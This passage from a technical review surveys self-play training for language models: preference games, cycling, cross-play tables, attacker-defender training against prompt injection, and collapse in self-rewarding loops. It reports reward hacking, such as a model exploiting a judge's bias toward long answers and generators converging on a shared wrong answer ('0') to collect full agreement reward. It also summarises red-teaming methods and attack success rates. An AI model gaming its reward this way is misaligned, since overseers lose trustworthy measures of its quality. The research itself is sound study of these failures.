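ONPO and COMAL avoid the estimate by training on pairs of answers. The judge picks the winner of each pair, and the loss pushes the winner's log-probability up relative to the loser's by $\eta/2$. If the pairs are random samples from the right policy, the errors in individual verdicts average out and the minimiser is the exact update. But in the language-model experiments, the researchers sampled five or eight answers per prompt and kept only the best and the worst. This gives a clearer training signal, but the proof no longer applies because the pairs are not random samples.

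### Tests on small games

Liu and colleagues tested several methods on a game with three answers, in which B beats A 90% of the time, C beats B 90% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. In the only equilibrium, A and C each have probability 4/11 and B has probability 3/11. All methods started from 20% A, 50% B and 30% C and used enough comparisons per round to keep sampling error small.

Direct preference optimisation, repeated on new answers in each round, cycled between policies that each gave a single answer almost every time. Each round trained the model towards one answer, and the next round's comparisons favoured the answer that beat it. SPPO and iterative IPO, a pairwise method whose exact update is multiplicative weights, also cycled. COMAL converged to the equilibrium, whereas INPO, an earlier method with a fixed reference, settled at a different point.

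These results match the theory closely, but they come from a game with a strong cycle and only three answers. Wang and colleagues measured the duality gap on Kuhn poker, a card game small enough to compute exact best responses, and found that standard reinforcement learning methods had poor last iterates. Neither test measures how strong the cycles are in human preferences about long texts.

### Language-model experiments

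Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for three rounds, with 20,000 prompts in each. The judge was PairRM, a frozen preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, corrected for answer length, rose from 17.1% to 24.8% after the first round, 26.9% after the second and 28.5% after the third. The same method raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate from 22.9% to 38.8%.

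They also published a table of win rates between checkpoints from different rounds and methods, which is close to a cross-play table. Each newer checkpoint beat the older ones from the same method. This is weak evidence against cycling, because a multiplicative-weights update raises the probability of exactly the answers that beat the current policy, so the next policy beats the current one even on an outward spiral. In the 70% game with $\eta=1$, an old checkpoint would start to beat the newest one only after about half a lap, or 27 rounds.

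The same table shows a weakness in PairRM as a judge. When PairRM judged, the third-round model from iterative IPO beat the third-round model from SPPO. But on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, IPO's length-corrected win rate fell from 23.8% after one round to 20.1% after three, while its average answer grew from 1,693 to 2,760 characters. Wu and colleagues suspect that IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias toward long answers.

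Wang and colleagues ran MPO on Gemma-2B for three rounds of safety training, using a preference model they had trained beforehand. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with the starting model's. The trained model won 51.8% of comparisons and lost 21.7% after one round, and won 79.5% and lost 9.6% after three. A model trained without self-play on the same number of prompts won only 30.1% and lost 15.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to a fixed opponent. In a four-round run on Llama-3-8B, the average score on six general benchmarks rose only from 33.2% to 34.0%.

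ONPO has some of the largest gains over rival methods. Starting from Mistral-7B-Instruct and using a frozen judge with eight billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues report a length-corrected win rate of 42.8% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 35.3% for INPO and 33.1% for SPPO. With a Llama-3 model, ONPO reached 48.6% against INPO's 44.2%, but scored slightly lower on a second benchmark, Arena-Hard (36.4% against 37.0%). These results support the optimistic update as a training method, but they don't show that its advantage comes from damping a cycle.

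Only Liu and colleagues trained for long enough to have much chance of seeing a cycle. They ran Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations of about 10,000 prompts each, with a frozen eight-billion-parameter judge that also scored the results. COMAL and the weakly penalised version of INPO shared their first 12 iterations. COMAL then replaced its reference policy with the current one and kept improving until the sixth pass through the data, while INPO began to decline after the fifth.

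Liu and colleagues suspect that INPO had begun to converge or overfit. It could also have been cycling, but their progress curves might not show this because they average each checkpoint's win rate over seven fixed opponents. A cycling model could gain against some of these opponents while losing to others, leaving its average almost unchanged.

COMAL's best checkpoint beat every other method's best checkpoint in more than half of their comparisons, and Liu and colleagues present this as a clear advantage. But its win rate against weakly penalised INPO was 51.3%. With 805 test instructions, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, so the two models could easily be equally good.

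In theory, the trained policy should have a win rate of at least 50% against every possible policy, but comparing it with a few existing checkpoints can't test that. The main language-model experiments with SPPO, MPO, COMAL and ONPO don't train a new rival against the frozen final model, so they don't estimate the duality gap. Zhou and colleagues also evaluate EGPO's language models by win rates between trained models.

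### Rival claims to be first

Liu and colleagues describe COMAL as the first method for language-model alignment with proven last-iterate convergence to an equilibrium of the original game. Wang and colleagues' MPO paper, from the same year, also proves convergence to such an equilibrium, using the same scheme of solving and resetting. COMAL's comparison table omits MPO, and the MPO paper's review of related work doesn't discuss COMAL. Both cite Perolat and colleagues, who had already used the scheme for other games, so the two papers' shared contribution is applying it to language models.

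Zhang and colleagues say that previous methods lacked ONPO's geometric last-iterate rate. This is fair for the original game if the equilibrium is unique, because MPO's geometric rate holds only within each penalised game. The proof of ONPO's rate is taken from a 2020 analysis of optimistic methods. Zhou and colleagues' comparison table lists ONPO as converging only on average, which doesn't match the NeurIPS 2025 version of the ONPO paper.

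### Constraint weights as the opponent

In safety-constrained alignment, the developer wants the most helpful model whose rate of harmful answers stays below a limit. The model's opponent can be a set of weights, one for each constraint, instead of a second policy. Each weight rises while the model violates the constraint and falls while the model is below the limit. Optimistic primal-dual alignment, a method from February 2026, applies optimistic updates to both the model and the weights.

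A small example shows why this could help. Suppose a model gives a risky but more helpful answer with probability $x$, gains $x$ in helpfulness, and must keep $x$ at or below 0.2. With constraint weight $\lambda$, the model raises and the weight lowers

$$x-\lambda(x-0.2).$$

The solution is $x=0.2$ and $\lambda=1$. With $u=x-0.2$ and $v=\lambda-1$, the payoff becomes $0.2-uv$, which is the game $xy$ with the roles reversed and a constant added. Plain simultaneous updates therefore spiral outward until they reach a bound. The model becomes too risky, the weight rises, the model becomes too cautious, and the weight falls. The average model over a run could stay within the limit while the deployed checkpoint broke it. Optimistic updates spiral inward here if the steps are small enough.

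The weights follow a fixed rule, so this opponent is much simpler than a trained critic. The method still depends on the model or procedure that measures harm. If that measure misses some harmful answers, training can converge to a policy that gives them freely.

### The judge stays frozen

These guarantees assume that the preference model never changes, and the developers in the experiments above froze it before training. Munos and colleagues give one reason this might be safer than freezing a reward model. A reward model's score for an answer depends on which other answers it was compared with in the training data, so the score becomes outdated as the generator changes. A preference model takes both answers as input and, with unlimited data, would learn the same probabilities whichever policy wrote the answers. PairRM's apparent bias towards longer answers shows that real preference models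 don't meet this ideal.

Retraining the judge during a run would change the game. If the judge in the 70% game came to prefer C to A 90% of the time, the equilibrium would move from a third each to 25% A, 50% B and 25% C. B's share changes most, although the judge's preferences between B and the other two stay the same. The theorems don't establish whether the policies could track an equilibrium that shifts repeatedly. If the judge also has an objective of its own, the game has three players, and the symmetry that lets one policy play both sides no longer describes the whole system.

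## Keeping earlier opponents in training

In most of the methods described so far, each model trains against its opponent's latest version or one close to it. A model that adapts to the latest opponent may get worse against older ones, so a strategy that had stopped working can succeed again. To prevent this, a developer can save earlier opponents and keep training the model against them.

### Responding to the whole history

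George Brown proposed the oldest method of this kind, fictitious play, in 1951. In each round, a player looks at how often the opponent has used each strategy so far and plays the best response to that mixture.

The version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win with rock counts double shows why the history matters. Its equilibrium is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. If the opponent has played rock $r$ times, paper $p$ times and scissors $s$ times, then rock would have earned $2s-p$ against that record, paper $r-s$ and scissors $p-2r$. If both players open with rock, then always play the move that would have earned the most, switching moves when there is a tie, they next play paper three times, scissors twice and rock twice. After that they repeat four papers, two scissors and two rocks, which matches the equilibrium proportions.

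The table compares this with responding only to the last move, where the average stays near a third each.

| Rounds | Gap of the averages, responding to the last move | Gap of the averages, responding to the history |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 | 0.002 |

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages in fictitious play converge to equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, though convergence can be much slower than in this example. The last iterate doesn't converge here, because each player still uses a single, beatable move in every round.

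### Response oracles

Nobody can count how often a language model has used each of its possible strategies, or compute an exact best response to it. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), replace the strategies with saved models and the exact best response with a training run. The developer repeats four steps:

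1. Save each player's newest model and add it to that player's collection.
2. Play every saved model of one player against every saved model of the other, and record the average results in a payoff table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and choose a mixture of saved models for each player, for example the Nash equilibrium of that small game.
4. Train a new model for each player against opponents drawn from the other player's mixture, which stays frozen.

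Since the opponents don't change during the fourth step, each new model faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a fixed objective.

The mixture determines whether the method cycles. If all the weight goes to the newest opponent, PSRO becomes iterated best response, which rotates through rock, paper and scissors forever. Equal weights on all past opponents give a form of fictitious play. With equilibrium weights, PSRO solves the double-rock game after training two responses. If it starts from rock, the first response is paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium of the two-move table is to play only paper, and the next response is scissors. The table now contains all three moves. Its equilibrium is a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors, and no further response can gain anything against it.

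If a new response gains nothing against the mixture, the mixture is an equilibrium of the full game, provided that training would have found a better response if one existed. Reinforcement learning on a language model is not guaranteed to find one, so the measured gain is only a lower bound on what the best opponent could achieve.

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) describes the equilibrium mixture as a substitute for the "best agent", which may not exist in a game with cycles. The paper therefore changes the goal of training from finding a single best model to expanding the range of strategies in the collection.

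### Reading a cross-play table

The payoff table from the second step is a cross-play table, and a developer can also build one just to check a run for cycling. Suppose a self-play run saves four versions of a model, and each new version beats the previous one by 0.2, measured as its share of wins minus its share of losses. The model could be improving steadily or cycling, and the developer can only tell which by also testing new versions against older ones.

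| Margin of version 4 against | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | +0.6 | +0.4 | +0.2 |
| Cycling | −0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* proves that any such game splits into a transitive part, in which each model has a fixed strength, and a cyclic part. For a finite table of results, a model's strength is its average margin against all versions, including 0 against itself. The difference between two models' strengths is the transitive part of their margin, and the remainder is the cyclic part. In the steadily improving run, the strengths are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, and their differences match every margin exactly. In the cycling run, where version 1 beats version 4 and versions two apart draw, all four strengths are zero, so the results are entirely cyclic.

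Most games have both strategies that differ in overall strength and strategies of similar strength that beat one another in cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), as summarised in *A-PSRO* (2023), compare this structure to a spinning top, whose height represents strength and whose width represents the variety of cycling strategies at each level of strength. According to *A-PSRO*, gradient-based training often stalls among these cycles instead of progressing to stronger strategies.

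When an attacker plays a defender, the table has one in the rows and the other in the columns. If both improve steadily, each later attacker succeeds more often against every defender, and each later defender resists every attacker better. In a run that cycles, attackers do well against defenders from one part of the run and badly against the rest.

As with SPPO's checkpoints, a slow cycle looks like steady progress in a cross-play table if the saved versions cover less than half the cycle. The table also includes only opponents that someone has trained, so it can show a cycle but not that the models are at equilibrium.

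### Evolving programs against their predecessors

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) directly tested the effect of keeping a longer history of opponents. The experiments used Core War, a programming game from 1984 in which short assembly programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) proposes changes to warriors, and an evolutionary search keeps the ones that fight best against the champions of the last $K$ rounds. The best new warrior becomes the next champion. Only the warriors evolve, because the language model's weights stay fixed.

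The researchers started runs from 96 human-written warriors. They counted a cycle whenever one champion beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Increasing $K$ from 1 to 10 cut the number of cycles across all runs by 77%.

This is good evidence that a longer history suppresses cycling in this game, but it doesn't show how common cycles were to begin with. If coin flips decided every match, a quarter of all triples would be cycles. Each result was an average over 20 random starting positions, so closely matched warriors could form some cycles by chance.

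The champions improved even as they cycled. On average, later champions beat or tied with more of the 317 human-written warriors used as an outside benchmark, at every history length, including $K=1$. A rising score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't rule out a lot of cycling.

The champions' behaviour also changed less from round to round as the runs went on. Kumar and colleagues expected some of this, because each new champion is a smaller share of the growing set of opponents. More surprisingly, separate runs produced warriors that behaved increasingly alike, though their code stayed just as varied. Both trends were weak, and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

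The result may not transfer to training a language model's weights. A warrior has at most 100 instructions, so saving one takes almost no storage. Each round's search also started from all the earlier champions, so the old solutions remained available to build on. Training a neural network, by contrast, changes the weights that held its earlier skills.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has used joint training at a much larger scale to make its models resist prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an assistant reads, such as a web page. Both models are generators. The attacker writes the hidden instructions, and the defender tries to finish its original task without following them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red* that this training used about as much computing power as the main reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 models.

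Wallace and colleagues' evidence about training dynamics comes from smaller controlled runs. The attacker started from an internal model without safety training, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker's success rate dipped each time the defender learned to resist a strategy, then recovered as the attacker found another. The researchers describe this as healthy learning, but the success rate would rise and fall similarly if the attacker were returning to strategies that the defender had forgotten.

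Their cross-play results help rule this out. When they tested saved attackers against saved defenders, later attackers were "nearly monotonically better" at breaking all the defenders, including the early ones. If the attacker had simply been rotating through strategies, some later versions should have done clearly worse against some of the saved defenders.

The choice of opponents also affected how varied the attacks were. In preliminary runs with one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. With many defenders that resisted different attacks, it learned to look for each one's weakness. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often failed against the others. Experiments with frozen defenders can show the benefit of varied opponents, but they can't show whether joint training is stable.

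These are the developer's own figures, about models that outsiders can't retrain. The comparison of saved versions shows that the attackers improved steadily, but a cycle could also show up as later defenders losing to early attackers. Wallace and colleagues report that the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose roughly steadily, which is encouraging but less direct evidence against a cycle. They give no figures for the single-defender runs. They also say that an attacker trained alone against a defender did worse against unfamiliar defenders, but they don't show the results. No experiment compares joint training with and without earlier defenders, so the benefit of keeping them is unknown.

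It is also unclear how closely the controlled runs resemble the final one. The abstract describes defenders that train at the same time as the attacker, but the account of the final run lists past models up to GPT-5.5 as its defenders. OpenAI then used the finished attacker's output to train GPT-5.6, and the attacker's success rate on a held-out set of scenarios fell below 4%. A stronger test would be to train a new attacker against the frozen GPT-5.6.

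### Four ways to remember, or forget

Four other pipelines train opposed models but differ in how much of the past they keep.

| Method | What changes during the run | What it keeps | What it returns | Evidence of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | one model that plays attacker and defender | no earlier opponents | one model | training curves from three runs |
| AdvGame | separate attacker and defender | a moving average of each model's weights | one model per role | training curves |
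| Code-A1 | a model that writes code and one that writes tests | tests that the code still fails | one model per role | an informal argument |
| COvolve | programs that act and programs that define their environments | every program | a mixture of programs | payoff tables, mainly from one run |

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* presents Self-RedTeam, a method whose reinforcement learning uses only newly generated exchanges, which a frozen classifier judges. To preserve the model's conversational quality, the full method also trains it on a fixed set of 30,000 examples with answers from the original model. The paper's theorem states that a defender at a Nash equilibrium gives a safe response to every prompt, assuming that a plain refusal scores zero. The defender can always refuse, so its expected score at equilibrium must be at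 least zero. If any prompt led to a response with a negative score, the attacker would gain by always using that prompt, which cannot happen at equilibrium.

The theorem holds only if training reaches an equilibrium, and "safe" means safe according to the judge. In the experiments, the attacker's success declined as the defender improved, which is consistent with convergence but doesn't show whether old attacks would work again. The paper's main text has no cross-play table.

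Self-RedTeam provides better evidence on variety than GPT-Red. When the attacker trained against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used a single tactic, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% when the defender learned too. An opponent that keeps changing can therefore prevent some narrowing of tactics even if the developer saves no earlier versions.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, introduce AdvGame, which trains separate attacker and defender models in a non-zero-sum game. They argue that if the attacker received the opposite of the defender's reward, it could win by making the defender write nonsense. Their attacker is instead rewarded when the defender helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one.

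AdvGame generates its training data with moving averages of the two models' weights. Paulus and colleagues found that this gave smoother training and a safer defender than sampling from the current models. The average damps recent swings, but it doesn't preserve opponents from early in a run, which can last up to 1,000 steps. The paper gives a decay rate of 0.95, which normally means that the average keeps 95% of its old value at each step, so the original weights would contribute only 0.6% after 100 steps. The printed formula instead gives the newest weights 95% of the total, which would make the original weights fade even faster.

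They also argue that an idealised version of the game has a unique equilibrium, which would make a mixture of defenders unnecessary. The defender reads each attack before answering, so it could choose the best reply to each prompt, whatever the attacker usually does. The attacker would then face a fixed defender and would have a single best strategy, because it is penalised for leaving the reference policy. Cycling could still arise in practice, for example because learning to handle one attack changes the network's replies to others.

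However, the derivation lets the defender's reply depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, and the defender sees neither. If the same wording can disguise a harmful request or express an innocent one, the best reply depends on how often the attacker uses it for each. The defender must then guess, as in matching pennies, and the players' strategies can cycle as each adapts to the other.

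Paulus and colleagues also tested the finished defenders with automated searches for new attacks. These tests come closer to measuring what an opponent could gain than a cross-play table does. With seven-billion-parameter defenders, a method that writes readable prompts succeeded 45.0% of the time against the original model, 37.2% against Self-RedTeam and 7.2% against AdvGame. But a method that searches for unreadable strings succeeded 25.3% of the time against AdvGame, slightly more often than against Self-RedTeam. The penalty keeps AdvGame's attacker close to ordinary language, so the defender was trained on few such strings.

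*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) saves old tests instead of old models. One model writes programs, and a second reads each program and writes five tests intended to break it. A reference solution provides an outside check for correcting or removing invalid tests. For each question, a "Mistake Book" stores tests that the code model has failed. Half of the code model's reward comes from its pass rate on these stored tests and half from its pass rate on new ones.

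Saving tests takes far fewer resources than saving networks, but the book's method deletes a test once the code model passes it. If the model later repeats the mistake, nothing will catch it until the test model finds that test again. In rock-paper-scissors, this rule would not stop the cycling, because a player could forget each opposing move as soon as it had learned to beat it. Cycling is less of a problem in programming, because one correct program passes every valid test, so the code model doesn't need to mix strategies. The authors expect the two models to reach an equilibrium eventually, but they don't prove it. Keeping a sample of the passed tests would take few resources and help guard against forgetting.

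### A mixture from COvolve

*COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) applies PSRO most directly. A language model, GPT-5.2, writes environments, such as mazes and traffic scenes, and programs to solve them. The researchers run every program 100 times in every environment and calculate the mixture of programs with the best worst-case success rate. The language model then writes several new environments, and the researchers add the one where this mixture does worst to the collection.

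In this method, new environments respond to the whole mixture of programs, but each new program responds only to the latest environment. The newest program may therefore fail in older environments, so the mixture has to give weight to older programs too.

To test the equilibrium mixture, the researchers compared it with using only the latest program and with choosing among all programs with equal probability. In a driving town not used in the run, the equilibrium mixture had a success rate of 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the latest program and 0.13 for equal weighting. On three maze tests, the equilibrium mixture and the latest program succeeded every time, while equal weighting had success rates between 0.62 and 0.86. Equal weighting did badly because it kept using weak early programs.

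The mixture's advantage over the latest program is less certain. It appeared only in the driving test, where results came from two runs and varied by almost as much as the methods differed. In the environments created during training, the mixture retained performance on earlier environments that the latest program lost. But Sygkounas and colleagues mainly report one representative run for this comparison, and they chose the mixture's weights using those same environments. As in the Core War experiment, the language model itself did not learn.

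### What a history costs

Storing old models is affordable for a well-funded developer. Twenty attackers and twenty defenders of eight billion parameters each, stored as 16-bit numbers, take 640 gigabytes. The cross-play table needs 400 pairings, or 40,000 exchanges at 100 per pairing. Adding one more model to each side requires 41 new pairings. If the judge is also trained, and twenty versions of it are saved, the 400 pairings become 8,000 combinations of attacker, defender and judge.

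With a hundred exchanges per pairing, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so chance can easily create the appearance of a cycle between similar models or hide a real one. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes 2,500 exchanges per pairing, or a million for all 400 pairings.

Training usually takes the larger share of resources. PSRO trains a new response for every player in each round, and a game with many distinct strategies may need many rounds. Using old opponents during training also means loading several large models into memory or repeatedly swapping them. Simpler joint training already takes a lot of compute. AdvGame used 16 high-end GPUs for up to 48 hours per run, and Self-RedTeam's reinforcement learning took 44–48% longer than training a defender on fixed attacks.

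The developer must also decide what to deploy. PSRO's guarantee applies to the mixture, not to its newest member, which may do well against the saved opponents but lose to a new one. As with an average iterate, deploying the mixture requires the developer to either keep several models available or train one to imitate them, and the copy might not behave like the original. Methods that use earlier opponents only during training, as when a verifier learns from a mixture of earlier provers, return a single model that can be deployed directly, but PSRO's guarantee doesn't cover it.

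A mixture can be a poor choice for safety even if it is an equilibrium. The guarantee concerns the average result of one exchange, but an attacker can often retry in a new conversation. If one vulnerable model makes up 5% of the mixture, a prompt that always works on that model has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

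## Outside checks and collapse onto false agreement

The methods described so far aim to stop a run from cycling or diverging. They don't prevent collapse onto an equilibrium where wrong answers earn the full reward. Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself is one of the quickest ways to cause this collapse.

### When agreement is the reward

Without an answer key, a developer can sample several answers to each question and treat agreement among them as a sign of correctness. Suppose each answer's reward is the share of samples that match it. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p_a$ and the sample is large, that answer earns about $p_a$, and the average reward is

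$$\sum_a p_a^2,$$

the probability that two samples agree. This reaches its maximum of 1 whenever the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong.

For example, suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 45% of the time and one particular wrong answer 55% of the time. Under multiplicative weights with a step size of 1, the wrong answer's probability rises to 73% after four rounds and 99% after nine. The average reward rises from 0.51 to 0.98 while accuracy falls from 45% to 1%. Training doesn't cycle, because every update increases the same function, and it converges on whichever answer was more common at the start.

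Many language-model pipelines use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If 15 of 16 samples give the same wrong answer and one is right, the right answer gets a score of −3.87 and the others get 0.26 each. Once all 16 agree, every score is zero and the reward gradient is zero too. Only a penalty for deviating from the reference policy could then change the model.

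*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result for majority voting, where the most common answer serves as the answer key. The probability of the model's most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not it is correct. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an extreme example. At step 846 of training on science questions with majority votes, a three-billion-parameter model was answering 0 to every question. In one case it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, but still gave 0 as its final answer. Every sample answered 0, so each earned the full reward.

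*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that majority answers are wrong far more often on harder benchmarks. *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training on majority votes with training on true answers, using competition mathematics problems. Agreement among the model's answers rose much faster under voting, without a matching gain in accuracy. According to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, training on majority votes can improve a model at first and then collapse.

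Wrong votes don't always do this much harm. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines when votes can replace verified answers, a question it calls unsettled, and considers whether the errors share a component across a batch. Errors that push the model in unrelated directions can largely cancel out, but a habit of answering 0 doesn't cancel out because it is the same error on every question.

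### Filtering the tasks

When a model also writes its own questions, the questions can go wrong too. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single language model acts as both a proposer, which writes programming tasks, and a solver, which answers them. The solver is the generator in this report's terms. Running the code supplies the correct answers. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the parts of this loop to find out which one keeps it stable.

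They trained a four-billion-parameter model for up to 700 steps. The proposer writes a Python function and an input, and the generator predicts what the program prints. The experiments varied three settings:

- The filter, which the paper calls a "gate", admits a task only if the program runs successfully and gives the same output twice. With the filter off, any task in a readable format enters the training pool.
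- The generator earns a reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with the rest of its 16 samples.
- The proposer earns 1 minus the generator's pass rate. The pass rate counts matches with either the real output or the output that the proposer itself claimed.

Pu and colleagues ran seven of the eight combinations, on Python and on a small synthetic language. The table shows accuracy on test questions.

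| Filter | Proposer's reward uses | Generator's reward uses | Python | Synthetic language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| On | real output | real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | real output | agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | its own claim | agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | real output | real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | its own claim | real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
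| Off | real output | agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | its own claim | agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On Python, every filtered run learned and every unfiltered run collapsed, regardless of the rewards. Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability, and that none of the rewards they tested produces it without one.

The unfiltered runs failed in two ways. Generators rewarded for agreement converged on shared wrong answers. When generators were instead rewarded for matching the real output, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, the display of decimals or side effects. Matching one run of such a program is partly luck, so the reward carried little information. This is a better explanation for why learning stopped than for why accuracy fell so far below its starting value.

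The results on the synthetic language qualify this conclusion. Its expressions combine 15 operators and two integer variables, and each valid expression has exactly one integer value. Without the filter, generators rewarded for the real output scored 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 0.53 before training. With 150 test questions per run, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so neither run clearly differs from the starting model. A truth-based reward can therefore prevent collapse on its own if every task has a single definite answer. Pu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the language itself provides the well-defined tasks that training needs, as a filter would otherwise do.

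The filtered runs also don't show that a closed loop is safe, because the filter runs every program and so is an outside check on the tasks, even when the generator's reward ignores the output. The filter probably makes the false solution harder to reach, since clear programs have a correct answer that samples can agree on, but it doesn't remove that solution. A generator that always answered 0 would still earn full agreement on clear programs.

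A longer run might still collapse. The science model that always answered 0 had trained on questions with definite answers, and for more steps than any of Pu and colleagues' runs. Also, by the end of their filtered runs, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks were entering the training pool, which left little to learn from.

### A truth-checked proposer and a leaky filter

Pu and colleagues track false agreement by subtracting the generator's accuracy from its agreement reward. On Python without the filter, this gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, so the samples agreed almost perfectly and were almost all wrong.

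The collapse came sooner when the proposer's reward used the real output, an effect the paper calls the "Grounded Proposer Paradox". The paper attributes this to the proposer writing clean, well-structured programs, on which the generator quickly reaches agreement. That explanation fits poorly with the paper's statement elsewhere that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks.

The rewards may also explain the collapse. A truth-checked proposer earns the most from tasks that the generator gets wrong, so it steers training towards questions where most of the generator's samples give the same wrong answer. The agreement reward then strengthens that majority. If every sample gives the same wrong answer, the proposer and the generator both earn the maximum reward of 1, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

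The effect may not be general. On the synthetic language, the run with the truth-checked proposer ended with higher accuracy than the run without it (0.38 versus 0.18). The paper also doesn't report repeated runs.

In a further experiment, the filter let through a fixed share of the invalid tasks, while the generator's reward was based on agreement and the proposer's on its own claims. With no leak, the gap between reward and accuracy was 0.16 and test accuracy was 0.674. With a 5% leak, the gap rose to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed, at 0.668. Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak, then fell to 0.004 at 40%. This collapse did not show up in a broader average over several kinds of test question, which was 0.329 with a 40% leak, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

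Earlier theory for fixed tasks predicts that learning continues as long as the filter is more likely to admit valid tasks than invalid ones. This condition holds here for any leak below 100%, so the collapse at 40% suggests that feedback through the proposer is responsible. As the proposer gets worse, the same leak also makes a larger share of the admitted tasks invalid. With a 5% leak, that share is about 5% when half the proposer's tasks are valid, but almost half when only one in twenty is.

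Pu and colleagues also introduced the 5% leak after 150 strictly filtered steps. Accuracy matched the strict run until step 400, then fell to 0.420 by step 450, when the strict run was at 0.674. Oddly, the late leak did more damage than the same leak from the start. Chance differences between runs may be large, which would make the exact thresholds unreliable.

### Longer runs without an answer key

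In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) train a proposer and a generator that both start from the same model. They use no program to check the answers and instead take the majority vote among the generator's samples as the answer key. *R-Zero* reports average gains of 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning for a four-billion-parameter model.

The proposer gets the highest reward for questions that the generator answers consistently about half the time. This discourages questions on which the samples already agree, so it works against an immediate collapse. It also moves training towards questions where the majority answer is less trustworthy.

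Multi-Agent Evolve, in which one network poses questions, answers them and grades both, appears to last longer than *R-Zero*. Chen and colleagues report improvement for over 250 steps, compared with 45 generator steps and 15 proposer steps in *R-Zero*, with the same batch size. The *R-Zero* figures show how long its published run lasted, not when it would have failed. Later tests do suggest that *R-Zero* fails early. When Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran it as a baseline in *J-Zero*, its performance declined after two iterations.

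Chen and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time. The scores are averages over 22 benchmarks.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.33 |
| Full method | 59.87 |
| No training for the answering role | 57.79 |
| No training for the questioning role | 57.90 |
| No training for the judging role | 57.24 |
| No filter on questions | 56.15 |
| No reward for correct format | 59.44 |

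The question filter matters most, since removing it eliminates most of the gain. It admits a question to the training pool only if the judge scores it at least 0.7 out of 1. Chen and colleagues write that the runs stayed stable when training was switched off for any one role, so training the judge is probably not what kept them stable.

During training, nothing checked the judge's assessments against correct answers, and the filter relied on the judge's own assessment of each question. The paper's analysis of training tracks the number and difficulty of the questions, but not the judge's accuracy. The final benchmarks use correct answers, so the gains are real, but the benchmarks don't measure how accurate the judge remained.

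Other parts of the design may also have helped. The judge scores each answer separately on a written scale, so answers earn nothing just for agreeing with each other. It is rewarded only for format, so its training doesn't push it towards leniency. But its standards can still drift, because the same network is learning to ask and answer questions. In most versions, the developers also seeded the pool with 967 real questions, without answers. A version that started from 16 questions written by the model itself still reached 58.51.

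The starting model's skill may be another reason. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* notes that a judge's pass rate can exceed the true accuracy by at most 1 minus that accuracy. A generator that is already right 80% of the time can therefore gain at most 20 percentage points by fooling the judge. Chen and colleagues' model scored above 80% on school mathematics, but a proposer that keeps making problems harder creates more room to fool the judge. When *More Convincing, Not More Correct* replaced the judge's verdict with an exact match against the correct answer, self-play no longer inflated the pass rate.

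### One outside check per answer

In *RLAC*'s biography game, the validator checks a single claim, and the result decides which model gets the reward, so the critic and the generator can't both win by agreeing. The critic also gets no reward for inventing a claim, because the validator checks that the claim appears in the biography.

The critic makes a single check much more informative than checking a fact at random. At the end of training, the larger generator's biographies contained about 24 correct facts and 3 incorrect ones. Checking one fact at random would find an error only 11% of the time, so most flawed biographies would earn the full reward.

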